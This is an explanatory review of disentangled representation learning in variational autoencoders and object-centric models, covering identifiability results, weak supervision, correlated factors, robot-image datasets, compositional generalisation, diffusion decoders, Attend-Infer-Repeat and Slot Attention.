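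Most of the methods push the sampled values of the latent variables towards independence, but researchers usually take the encoder's means as the code. The study also found that as the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the samples generally fell while that of the means generally rose, except in the form of DIP-VAE that directly penalises covariance between the means.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a later classifier needed. This is only weak evidence that disentanglement does not help, because the methods did not reliably produce disentangled codes. The study also used one architecture and penalty strengths fixed in advance, so a different setup could work better. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study with over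 14,000 models and an eighth dataset, reached the same main conclusions.

### Restricting the model

The most direct way around the theorem is to rule out the rotated decoder. An ordinary VAE already does this to some extent, because its diagonal covariance favours latent variables that change the image in orthogonal ways. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) turns this preference into a definition of factors as properties whose effects on the image are orthogonal at every point.

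Position and size can meet this condition. Moving a square to the right brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens them along its left edge, while enlarging it about its centre brightens both. If we multiply the two changes pixel by pixel and add up the results, the right and left edges cancel, so the effects are orthogonal. They would not be orthogonal if the code stored the position of the left edge instead of the centre, because enlarging the square would then leave the left edge in place, with no change there to cancel the right edge. The definition therefore favours one way of measuring position over another.

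Orthogonality alone is not enough. If one unit of position and one unit of size change the image equally, the code is still orthogonal after a 45-degree rotation. Simon and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and scale of measurement, under either of two further conditions. The first is that the factors are independent and at most one follows a bell curve, which excludes our example, where both do. The second allows dependent factors, but their ranges must be bounded and every combination of values must be possible. The proofs also need technical assumptions about how the factors interact.

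Simon and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be described by x and y, or by a distance and an angle from some point, and both descriptions are orthogonal. Every combination of x and y is possible, but some combinations of distance and angle are not, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners. Of the two descriptions, only x and y therefore meets the condition. On a round field x and y would not meet it, because a ball at the far right can't also be at the top.

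They tested the theory with 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, on numerical data generated to satisfy their conditions. All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but only those with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects came close to recovering the factors. In a separate test on images, they replaced the diagonal Gaussian distributions of a β-VAE with a flow that can output more flexible ones. The mutual information gap fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3D Shapes.

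This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' test with a full covariance and extends it to a second dataset. But the evidence is uneven. The FactorVAE score on dSprites fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, well within the variation between runs, and a gap of 0.11 is already poor.

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, restricts the prior and the decoder instead. The rotation leaves a round bell curve unchanged, so Wu uses a mixture of bell curves that no shift, stretch or rotation maps onto itself. The decoder must consist of linear pieces, as in many standard networks. Under further conditions on how the pieces meet, the images determine the code up to one linear change and a shift. The linear change can still mix position with size. To rule that out, Wu also requires the latent variables to be independent within each bell curve, which leaves only their order, scale and starting point undetermined.

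Simon and colleagues' result adds restrictions that the impossibility theorem leaves out, so it does not contradict the theorem, although they present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Wu's result also adds such restrictions. Because it assumes that the distribution of images is known exactly, it does not guarantee that training will find the right code.

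Agreement between training runs would not show that the learned code matches the true factors either. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates consistency across runs from alignment with them. Every run could learn the same rotated code, which would be reproducible but still not match position and size.

### Pairs of images

Another reply is to give the network more than one image at a time. Suppose a second image shows our square at the same position but with a larger size, so that (p, s) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and only one number changes. In the rotated code, (0.71, 0.71) becomes (0, 1.41), so both numbers change. If we know that only one factor differs between the images, we can reject the rotated code without knowing which factor it was.

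Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove a general version of this. With unlimited pairs, it is enough to know how many factors change, provided the set of unchanged factors varies enough from pair to pair to isolate each factor. The factors must still be independent, and the image must determine their values.

In practice even the number of changes may be unknown, so their method estimates it. For each latent variable, it measures how far apart the encoder's bell curves for the two images are. It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference. It treats variables whose difference falls below the threshold as unchanged and averages their two curves, so both images must share the same value. The decoder then redraws both images from the adjusted codes.

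Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained on single images, across five datasets, including one of real photographs of a robot arm. The models trained on pairs were consistently better disentangled. The researchers could also select among them by reconstruction error, without labels, which had not worked for single images. The standard weight of β = 1 usually worked best, so a stronger penalty for departing from the prior was unnecessary once pairs supplied the missing information.

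The pairs were built from known factors, which guaranteed that some stayed the same. The method worked better when fewer factors changed. Neighbouring video frames might supply such pairs naturally, although the camera, lighting and several objects can all change at once.

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) examine what other kinds of partial information can guarantee. They split disentanglement into two properties. A latent variable is consistent with size if the size never changes while the variable is fixed. It is restricted to size if changing the variable changes nothing except size. The table shows how a code with two numbers, a and b, can have one property without the other.

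| How the decoder uses the code | a is consistent with size | a is restricted to size |
|---|---|---|
| size = a, position = b | yes | yes |
| size = a, position = a + b | yes | no |
| size = a + b, position = b | no | yes |

Pairs known to share the same size can enforce consistency. If the model has to reproduce such pairs by keeping a fixed and varying b, then a must determine size, though a may still affect position. Shu and colleagues prove that consistency for every factor is enough for full disentanglement, so adding pairs known to share the same position would rule this out. They also consider pairs labelled only by which object is larger, since these labels are often easier to collect than measurements.

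### When position and size are correlated

The theorem assumes independent factors, but real factors often depend on each other. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and height. We can imagine either changing alone, although tall people tend to have long feet.

The problem is worse for a VAE with the usual prior if the true factors are correlated. Suppose larger squares tend to be further to the right, with a correlation of 0.8 between position and size. The rotated variables u and v are then independent, with variances of 0.2 and 1.8. After rescaling, they match the prior exactly, while (p, s) does not. If the encoder adds almost no noise, a code that keeps position and size separate does worse on the VAE's training objective by about 0.51 nats per image. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally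 that when the latent variables are independent under the prior but the true factors are dependent, only an entangled code can fit the data perfectly.

Their experiments with 4,260 models show this effect. When they made object size correlate with viewing angle in 3D Shapes, the average entanglement score, which measures how hard the two are to separate in the code, rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation. The score for a typical uncorrelated pair of factors stayed near 0.09. The models often learned one variable for size and angle rising together and another for departures from that trend, much like v and u. The effect was smaller on dSprites, where the score for angle and horizontal position rose from 0.11 to 0.17.

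A few labels helped a great deal. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction to the two mixed variables, which reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels only lowered it to 0.15. Training on pairs that differed in one factor also worked, and often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the pairs preserved the correlation.

Simon and colleagues' approach avoids the conflict with the prior by learning how the factors depend on each other, but it still requires every combination of factor values to occur. In Träuble and colleagues' most strongly correlated data, some combinations of size and angle had practically zero probability.

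### Defining factors by transformations

These replies still leave open what makes position and size the right factors. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, look for the answer in transformations. Under their group-theory definition, mentioned earlier, each kind of transformation changes only one part of the code. In their example, an object on a grid can step horizontally or vertically and change colour around a circle of hues. If it steps off one side, it reappears on the opposite side.

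These transformations form a group, which means that any two in succession make another transformation in the group, and each can be undone. This group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes, so a disentangled code needs a separate part for each. For a scene w with code f(w), every transformation g must also have a matching change to the code, so that transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code:

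f(g·w) = g·f(w)

Under this definition, some properties cannot be separated. The result of turning an object about two different axes depends on the order of the turns, so rotations in three dimensions do not split into independent turns about x, y and z. A disentangled code must keep them together in one part. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* explains that position and size can be separated because moving and resizing an object gives the same result in either order.

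The parts need not correspond to individual numbers in the code, so our rotated code (u, v) meets the definition. Moving the square shifts the code along one diagonal, and resizing it shifts the code along the other. Neither u nor v alone represents position or size, so a reader would still have to find the diagonals.

It also needs someone to specify how the group is split, because the same group can be split in several ways. If the grid has as many columns as there are hues, we could treat "one step right and one step around the hue circle" as a single basic transformation, alongside ordinary colour changes. Combining the two still produces every horizontal move and colour change. A code that stored position and the difference between hue and horizontal position would then count as disentangled.

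Higgins and colleagues call splits that mix position and colour possible but not natural, and they assume a useful split is given. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) uses a stricter version that requires each change to the code to be linear, but this version also depends on a chosen split. Higgins and colleagues suggest that a system could discover a natural split by acting on its surroundings and observing what stays the same, but they leave this to later work.

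## Variational autoencoders on photographs and crowded scenes

Most of the results so far come from computer-drawn images with a known list of factors and every combination of their values. Photographs rarely come with either. They also contain fine detail, which a VAE drops when encoding it would increase the KL penalty more than it reduces reconstruction error, and they often show several objects. These difficulties have different causes, so a method that solves one may not solve the others.

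### Photographs of a robot arm

To score a code on photographs, researchers need photographs with known factors. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues built a machine to take them, described in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019). A robot arm held a 3D-printed object inside a box that kept out stray light, while three cameras photographed it from different heights. The object came in six colours, six shapes and two sizes. The background came in three colours, and each of the arm's two joints moved through 40 positions. Photographing every combination once produced 1,036,800 images. The dataset, MPI3D, also includes two simulated copies of the scene, a simplified one and one that looks almost exactly like the photographs.

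Gondal and colleagues trained the six methods from Locatello and colleagues' study on each version, with five penalty strengths and three random seeds, for 270 models in total. Reconstructions were worst on the real photographs and best on the simplified simulation.

Some of the best models separated camera height, background colour, object size and the two arm movements, though imperfectly. They struggled to tell apart some shapes, such as the cone and the pyramid, and some colours, such as olive and brown. Gondal and colleagues suggest that these differences change too little of the image. A new camera height alters pixels everywhere, but swapping a cone for a pyramid alters only a few near the object's edge. The VAE's loss adds up error across pixels regardless of their importance to a person, so such a small change has little effect on it.

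This also explains the blur. If the code does not specify whether the object is a cone or a pyramid, the decoder minimizes its expected error by drawing an average of the two, with soft edges where they differ.

Models trained on the simplified simulation failed completely to reconstruct real photographs. Those trained on the realistic simulation almost always got the background colour, the arm's pose and the camera height right, but often changed the object.

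The scene was much simpler than an ordinary photograph, with even lighting, a single object and factors that varied independently. So clutter and correlated factors can't explain the poor results.

### A larger network and pairs of images

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) uses a harder scene, in which a robot finger with three joints moves near a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's two coordinates, rotation and colour. The finger can hide part of the cube. Some combinations of factors are impossible because the finger can't pass through the cube. About 1.52 billion combinations remain, and the dataset contains simulated images of one million of them, at 128 by 128 pixels. It also includes 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

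With the small network from Locatello and colleagues' study, no model captured every factor or produced good images. The cube's rotation and the lowest joint were hardest to capture, again probably because they change few pixels.

Dittadi and colleagues then used an encoder with 23 convolutional layers instead of the usual four, and a matching decoder. Most of the new models captured the whole scene in detail, even when the finger was in front of the cube. The penalty on information remained, so the small network must have caused some of the earlier loss of detail.

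Better images did not lead to better separation of factors. Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. Only models trained on pairs reached high disentanglement, and 29% of those scored above 0.99 on the DCI disentanglement score. In some of these models, changing one latent variable at a time moved the fingertip through the cube, because the models had separated finger and cube well enough to generate combinations that could not occur in training.

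They also tested whether disentangled codes are more useful. For example, they trained a predictor to infer the factors from the codes of red cubes, then tested it on cubes of other colours. More disentangled codes gave smaller errors, provided the encoder had been trained on those colours. The benefit was strong for predictors built from decision trees, which use one number in the code at a time, but mild for small neural networks, which can partly separate factors that are mixed together in the code.

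The benefit of disentanglement was weaker for colours new to the encoder and minor at best for real photographs. Adding noise to the training images helped more, and the predictors then located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% on each axis. Disentanglement seems to help models that use the code much more than it helps an encoder given an unfamiliar kind of image.

### Several objects in one vector

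Both robot datasets have only one movable object besides the robot. Identical objects are a further problem for a code that stores each object's properties in a fixed place.

Suppose an image contains two identical squares, one at column 31 and row 20, the other at column 33 and row 44. A four-number code could list the left square first, as (31, 20, 33, 44). If we move the upper square three columns to the right, it becomes the right square, and the code becomes (33, 44, 34, 20). The image has barely changed, but two of the numbers have each changed by 24.

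A different ordering rule only moves the jump. If the two squares move halfway round a circle, each ends up where the other began. The final image is identical to the first, so the encoder must give it the same code. But if each square's numbers had changed smoothly along the way, they would now be swapped. Any code that gives each square its own numbers must therefore jump at some point. Such a jump is hard for a network to learn because its output usually changes smoothly with the image.

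A code can avoid the jump by storing quantities that don't depend on the order of the squares, such as their midpoint. But then no number describes just one square, so moving either square changes a number that describes both.

A varying number of objects is also a problem for a fixed-length code. A ten-number code with two coordinates per square has room for five squares. If there are fewer, it needs a way to mark the unused places. It can't represent a sixth square.

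These jumps don't depend on the VAE's loss, since an encoder trained with labels would also produce them if the labels listed the squares in a fixed order. They require objects that can be confused with each other, so they can't explain the entangled codes in Zaharia and colleagues' experiment, where a sharp white circle always differed from a blurred blob.

The usual remedy is to give each object its own slot and attach no meaning to the order of the slots. Dittadi (2022) argues in his thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, that separate object codes should in principle support symbolic reasoning and better generalisation. He adds that researchers still had a limited understanding of which built-in assumptions let a network learn good object codes without supervision.

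### Scoring without a list of factors

Researchers may not be able to tell whether a method has worked on ordinary photographs, because the usual disentanglement scores can only be computed when the true factors are known. Gondal and colleagues considered CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, suitable only for judging results by eye.

CelebA has yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling, and later work uses them for scoring. But people chose these labels, and they cover only some of what varies in the photographs. If neither the direction of the light nor the angle of the head has a label, a code that separates the two doesn't score any higher for it.

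Some disentanglement scores are hard to compute even with a complete list of factors. Dittadi and colleagues could not easily compute the 2017 β-VAE score or the FactorVAE score because some combinations of factor values are impossible in their robot data. They found DCI and the mutual information gap more useful.

Two substitutes for labels, paired images and simulation, have worked when researchers controlled the scene. With pairs of images, Dittadi and colleagues could select good models by reconstruction error, as Locatello and colleagues had done. Gondal and colleagues took the method and penalty strength that scored best on simulated images and compared them with a random choice on the photographs. Settings from the realistic simulation beat the random choice 72% of the time, and settings from the simplified simulation beat it 78% of the time.

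Settings transferred much less well between the unrelated datasets in Locatello and colleagues' study. The simulations probably did better because they copied the same scene with the same factors, which is rarely possible for photographs collected from the internet.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Someone who has seen squares on the left of a screen and hearts on the right can easily picture a square on the right. Researchers hoped that disentangled codes would let networks do the same. According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), early experiments with VAEs gave this idea some support, but later work showed the results were not robust.

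Much of the later evidence comes from Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3D Shapes with some images left out, then asked the networks to reconstruct the missing images. There were three levels of difficulty:

- **One small block of combinations is missing.** They divided the dSprites factors into ranges that gave 243 blocks and left out one, which contained ellipses in one corner at certain sizes and angles.
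- **Two familiar values never occur together.** They left out every square in the right half of the image, about a sixth of dSprites, but kept the squares on the left and the other shapes on the right.
- **Part of a factor's range is missing.** They left out every shape in the right half.

All the networks, even those with entangled codes, passed the small-block test, probably because their training data included very similar images. All of them failed the other two tests. For a square on the right, networks with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled networks drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

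Reconstruction might not be enough to make a network learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore tried a task that requires combining them. The network received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and was trained to output the first image with the shape from the second. The table shows its errors on dSprites, where lower is better.

| What training left out | DCI-based disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on left-out images |
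|---|---|---|---|
| One small block | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Two values together | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Part of a range | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The last row is the least surprising, because training never showed the network what the right half should look like. The middle row casts more doubt on the hope that separate factors can be recombined.

The failure could come from either the encoder or the decoder. To test the decoder alone, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and supplied the true factor values. Even with this perfectly disentangled code, the decoder could not draw the combinations missing from the training data.

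Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, then tested where the encoder placed images of unseen combinations, using the redrawing task to obtain highly disentangled codes. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the encoder shifted the codes for these images towards those of combinations it had seen in training. The shift was smaller on MPI3D, but the codes for unseen combinations were still less consistent than those for seen ones.

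Two further tests isolated the encoder's role in the failure. The first trained encoders directly on the true factor values, without a decoder. The second trained a whole network on every combination of those values, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing. The encoders failed in both tests. Together, the two papers show that the encoder and the decoder can each fail independently.

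The networks in the 2022 study could easily produce some new combinations, such as an unseen pair of floor and wall colours in 3D Shapes or an unseen pair of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. The two factors in each pair affect different pixels, so a network can handle each part of the image separately. But shape and position affect the same pixels, and the effect of one depends on the other. To draw a square in a new place, the network has to learn that position moves the whole shape.

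Montero and colleagues also tested a decoder that receives a copy of the code at every pixel, along with the pixel's coordinates. When all the images showed circles and training left out those in the middle, the encoder trained with this decoder placed the codes for the missing circles correctly. It failed when the images showed triangles and squares and only the squares were missing from the middle. They also tested a VAE with separate variables for discrete factors. It failed on dSprites too, which suggests that the problem isn't just that shape has no in-between values.

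These experiments used fairly small networks and simple scenes, so they don't show that a larger network trained on far more varied images would fail. Montero and colleagues raised the possibility that sufficiently rich training data could let a network succeed without disentanglement.

Disentangled codes can still be useful even if they don't help a network handle combinations missing from its training data. Van Steenkiste and colleagues took codes from 360 unsupervised models and used them to train 3,600 networks on visual puzzles, in which the network had to find the missing picture in a grid. Networks with more disentangled codes learned from fewer examples.

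### Diffusion models as decoders

More recent methods rely on a diffusion model for much of the image quality. A diffusion model is a network that turns noise into a realistic image by removing a little of it at a time. The code then only has to guide the result, without specifying every detail.

Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, first train one VAE for many values of β. Its encoder and decoder receive β as an extra input, and the loss is

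loss = (1 − β) × reconstruction error + β × KL divergence

This β runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the network is a plain autoencoder, at 0.5 it is an ordinary VAE, and at 1 the code carries no information about the image. A β of 4 in an ordinary β-VAE corresponds to 0.8 here, because 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4. A diffusion model then learns to move step by step from codes with high β to codes with low β, which are more detailed. The VAE's decoder produces an image from the more detailed code.

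The table shows two scores from tests on CelebA. The total AUROC difference (TAD) measures how exclusively single latent variables capture the labelled attributes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones, using features from an image-recognition network. DiffAE, InfoDiffusion and DisDiff are earlier diffusion-based methods.

| Model | TAD (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
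|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.088 | 99.8 |
| DiffAE | 0.155 | 22.7 |
| InfoDiffusion | 0.299 | 23.6 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 | 18.3 |
| Multi-β VAE | 0.378 | 17.9 |

All the diffusion-based methods produced far more realistic images than the β-VAE. The multi-β VAE also had the best TAD by a clear margin, but its lead over DisDiff in FID was well within the reported variation.

Training did not require attribute labels, but computing the TAD score did. The separation was less impressive on datasets with known factors. On 3D Shapes, the multi-β VAE had a mutual information gap of 0.42, against 0.41 for FactorVAE. On MPI3D it reached 0.15, against 0.10 for FactorVAE and 0.16 for InfoGAN-CR, which does not use a VAE. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and a mutual information gap of 0.15 is low.

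It is also unclear why this model's latent variables should line up with the factors. At any given β, the encoder described by Uppal and colleagues adds the same amount of noise to every latent variable. Rolínek and colleagues found that ordinary VAEs have a bias toward particular directions, but that bias depends on unequal noise. Any alignment in this model must therefore come from something else, such as the structure of the networks.

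A sharp image can show details that the code does not contain. If a code with high β leaves out the shape of an earring, the diffusion model can fill in a plausible one. Uppal and colleagues found that codes with lower β, which contain more information, gave images closer to the originals. To find out what the code represents, a researcher would have to run the diffusion model several times from the same code and check which details stay the same.

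*DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) applies diffusion to sequences, including video, audio and other measurements over time. It separates what stays the same throughout a sequence from what changes. For a video of someone speaking, the unchanging part of the code should hold the person's appearance, and the changing part their facial movements.

The encoder reads the whole sequence and produces one static vector, plus a small dynamic vector for each frame. The diffusion decoder receives both vectors and a noisy version of the frame, and learns to remove the noise. Because every frame gets the same static vector, the decoder can't use that vector alone to determine how one frame differs from the next. Keeping the dynamic vectors small leaves them little room to encode appearance. These two restrictions replace the extra penalties used in earlier methods, one of which needed five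 settings to balance its losses.

The video tests used faces from VoxCeleb and CelebV-HQ and people doing tai chi from TaiChi-HD. Zisling and colleagues report that DiffSDA outperformed recent methods for separating static and dynamic factors. Unlike those methods, DiffSDA lets static and dynamic factors depend on each other, which the researchers found improved generation quality by 13%.

DiffSDA needs no labels, but its designers decide in advance which vector is static and which are dynamic. This resembles symbolic disentanglement, except that each vector stands for a broad group of properties rather than a single property. The split also depends on the video. A parked car's position is static, but an approaching car's position and apparent size both change, so they belong in the same dynamic vector. After training, Zisling and colleagues look for finer factors by finding the directions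 along which each vector varies most, which a person must then interpret.

### Limits of the VAE and of unsupervised learning

The VAE is responsible for only some of these problems. The table shows how far each extends and what has eased it.

| Problem | How far it extends | What has eased it |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | VAEs in particular, especially with a high β or a small network | Larger networks and diffusion decoders |
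| Small details missing from the code | Any method that limits the information in the code | Larger networks in part; a diffusion decoder can hide the loss |
| Several codes that fit the images equally well | Any method that learns from single unlabelled images without further restrictions | Pairs, sequences or restrictions on the model |
| Identical objects | Any code with a fixed place for each object, with or without labels | Slots |
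| No list of true factors | Anyone who wants to score a code on ordinary photographs | Attribute labels, but only for the attributes they cover |
| Unseen combinations | The VAEs tested, and also encoders trained on the true factors | Little, when the factors affect the same pixels |

Blur is the problem that has eased the most. A stronger decoder does not remove the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues proved about which factor each number represents. Labels do remove it, but encoders trained with labels still fail on unseen combinations, misreading squares on the right after seeing them only on the left.

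## How position, size and pose are built into an object's code

Before training, a designer can fix the meaning of an object's position variable in several ways. In Attend, Infer, Repeat, the variable gets its meaning from the step that draws the object. Invariant Slot Attention uses a formula to compute position from the part of the image that a slot attends to. Supervised systems learn the variable's meaning from labels. All of these systems give each object its own set of variables instead of encoding a crowded scene in one vector.

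### One object at a time

Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016), in *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, extended the VAE to images with a varying number of objects. Their model, AIR, has three groups of variables for each object:

- "presence" is 1 if there is another object to describe and 0 if there isn't
- "where" holds three numbers, one for scale and two for position
- "what" is a learned appearance vector, with 50 numbers in the experiments on digits

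Eslami and colleagues call the "where" variables the object's pose, although here they include size and leave out rotation.

The encoder is a recurrent network, which runs in several steps. At each step, it takes in the image and its memory of the objects already described, and outputs a position and scale. The model crops that region, and a small VAE compresses the crop into the "what" vector and redraws it. The model pastes the redrawn patch onto a blank canvas at the same position and scale. After the last step, the canvas is the sum of all the patches, and training compares it with the original image.

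### Cropping and pasting with three numbers

AIR crops and pastes with a spatial transformer, a component that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015. It works out which point of the image each pixel of the crop should come from. Suppose coordinates run from −1 to 1 across both the image and the crop. The crop's pixel at (u, v) then takes its value from the image at (x, y):

```
[x]   [s  0  tx]   [u]
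[y] = [0  s  ty] × [v]
                   [1]
```

This is the same as x = s·u + tx and y = s·v + ty, where s is the scale and (tx, ty) is the position.

Our tilted square is centred at column 20 and row 40 of a 64-pixel image. Its bounding box is about 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the image's width, so s = 0.25. Column 20 becomes tx = −0.375, and row 40 becomes ty = 0.25. The left edge of the crop, u = −1, comes from x = −0.625, which is column 12. The right edge, u = 1, comes from column 28.

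Pasting runs the same equations backwards:

u = (x − tx) / s

v = (y − ty) / s

The canvas pixel at column 24 has x = −0.25, which gives u = 0.5, so the model takes its value from the point halfway between the patch's centre and its right edge. At column 44, u = 3, outside the patch, so the model draws nothing there.

Most of these points fall between pixels, so the transformer blends the nearest pixels. A small change in s or tx therefore changes the picture slightly, and training can adjust each value in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error. As with Jiang and Ahn's column formula, this needs no position labels.

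The matrix has no entry for rotation, so the appearance vector has to encode our square's 30-degree tilt. A designer could add an angle θ by replacing the two s entries with s·cos θ and the two zeros with −s·sin θ and s·sin θ.

### Deciding when to stop

At each step, the encoder outputs the probability that there is another object, and the model draws a 1 with that probability or a 0 otherwise. After a 1, the model describes another object, and after a 0, it stops. An image with two digits should give 1, 1, 0.

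The prior discourages unnecessary objects because it makes larger counts less likely. If each count is half as likely as the one before, an extra object adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss, plus the KL penalties for its "where" and "what" variables. Describing a real digit reduces the reconstruction error by much more than that, but describing an empty region does not reduce it.

Because presence is either 0 or 1, training can't adjust it by small amounts. Eslami and colleagues instead draw presence values at random, estimate which ones lead to a lower loss, and make those more likely. These estimates are noisy, so a second network predicts the typical loss, and training uses the difference between the actual loss and that prediction.

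AIR doesn't need a prescribed order for describing objects. The patches add up to the same image in any order, so the loss doesn't favour one, although identical objects still cause unavoidable jumps in the code. When Eslami and colleagues trained AIR three times with different random seeds, it learned different scanning orders, which seemed to depend on the digits' positions rather than their identities.

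### Counting digits without labels

The main experiment used 60,000 images of 50 by 50 pixels. Each contained zero, one or two non-overlapping handwritten digits, with equal probability. The model could take up to three steps and received no information about the digits' number, position or identity.

After training, AIR counted and located the digits accurately. It did not use the second step for images with one digit, and it never used the third. A classifier trained on few labelled examples could also use AIR's codes to add up two digits or tell whether they were in ascending order.

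Eslami and colleagues then tested the models on images with three digits, after training them on images with at most two. They compared AIR with DRAW, an earlier model that builds an image in 40 steps without separate variables for each object, and with DAIR, their own variant of AIR. The table gives each model's loss, where lower is better. The loss can be negative because pixel brightness is continuous.

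| Model | Up to two digits | Three digits |
|---|---|---|
| DRAW | −637 | −406 |
| AIR | −620 | −316 |
| DAIR | −611 | −424 |

AIR was effectively unable to count three digits in an image. Eslami and colleagues suspect that its memory had learned that a third digit never appears. DRAW redrew only two of the three digits.

DAIR's encoder works from the difference between the image and what has been drawn on the canvas so far. A digit missing from the canvas stands out in the same way whether it is the second or the third. DAIR generalised well to three digits, and did slightly better when it was trained on images with zero, one or three digits and tested on images with two. AIR and DAIR have the same named variables, so the names alone did not determine whether the model could handle a new number of digits.

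AIR also defines an object only as something that takes little information to describe separately. It split handwritten characters from 50 alphabets into pieces resembling pen strokes.

### Giving the model a 3D renderer

In another version of AIR, Eslami and colleagues supplied the entire decoder, using the graphics engine of the physics simulator MuJoCo to draw known 3D objects on a table. The "what" variable selects one of these objects, and the "where" variables give its two coordinates on the table and its rotation angle. Size needs no variable because each 3D model has a fixed size.

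Only the encoder needs training. The graphics engine can't calculate how its image would change with each input, so Eslami and colleagues changed each input in turn by 0.0001 and measured the effect on the image.

The first scenes contained a cube, a sphere or a cylinder. AIR accurately inferred the object's identity and pose from unlabelled images. An identical network trained on the true values had much more trouble with the cube's angle. A cube has the same quarter-turn symmetry as our square, so identical images can have four different labels, such as 30, 120, 210 and 300 degrees. If the network must give one number, it minimises its squared error by giving the average, 165 degrees. This is 45 degrees from the nearest correct angle, the largest possible error. AIR doesn't have this problem, because any of the four correct angles redraws the same image.

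The second set of scenes had up to three pieces of crockery. AIR mostly inferred their number, identities and positions correctly, and in one version it also inferred the camera angle. A network trained with labels performed poorly when the same item appeared more than once, because the labels listed identical items in an arbitrary order.

Inferring rotation was less successful in the version with a moving camera. The encoder received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and the loss compared blurred images, so Eslami and colleagues considered it essentially impossible to recover an accurate angle. They also applied AIR to photographs of plates on a table, after randomly varying the colours and sizes of the rendered objects during training. They said reliable transfer to real images was still a challenge, and they measured accuracy only on generated scenes.

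This version needs no labelled images, but it does need a 3D model of every object and a renderer whose images resemble the real ones.

### Slot Attention

AIR finds objects one after another, which makes it slow and hard to scale beyond a few simple objects, according to Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*. Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds them in parallel:

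1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, for example 16 by 16, and adds each location's coordinates to its features.
2. The slots start with random or learned values. At every location, each slot receives a score for how well it matches the features there.
3. The model converts the scores at each location into weights that add up to 1 across the slots. If two slots have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The slots therefore compete for each location.
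4. Each slot's weights determine an average of the features, and a small recurrent network uses that average to update the slot.

The model usually repeats steps 2 to 4 three times. The decoder then copies each slot to every location, adds the coordinates, and produces a picture and a mask for that slot. The masks determine how much each slot's picture contributes to the final image.

Slot Attention gives each object its own vector, but that vector has no separate variable for position. Position coordinates enter the vector along with information about colour and shape, and training determines how these properties mix.

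### Coordinates relative to the object

Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Slot Attention*, add an explicit position and size to each slot. They compute both from the slot's attention weights. Let xᵢ be the horizontal coordinate of location i, and wᵢ the slot's weight there, rescaled so that the slot's weights add up to 1. Position is the weighted average, and size is the spread around it:

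p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

s = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − p)²)

The model then replaces each coordinate with one relative to the slot:

relative coordinate = (xᵢ − p) / s

It does the same for vertical coordinates. Suppose a slot attends to three points at −0.2, 0 and 0.2, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its position is 0, and its size is √(0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04), or about 0.14. The table shows what happens if the object moves by 0.5 or doubles in size while the weights stay the same.

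| Object | Coordinates | Position | Size | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | −1.41, 0, 1.41 |
| Moved by 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.14 | −1.41, 0, 1.41 |
| Twice as large | −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 | −1.41, 0, 1.41 |

The relative coordinates are the same in all three cases. If the change also leaves the image features unaffected, p or s changes but the slot's appearance vector does not. The decoder uses the same relative coordinates to draw the object, so changing p or s should move or resize it, although how reliably this works has to be tested.

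The attention weights depend on the relative coordinates, which depend on p and s, which in turn depend on the weights. The model therefore starts with a random or learned guess for p and s and updates them in each round of attention. A final round recomputes p and s without changing the appearance vector.

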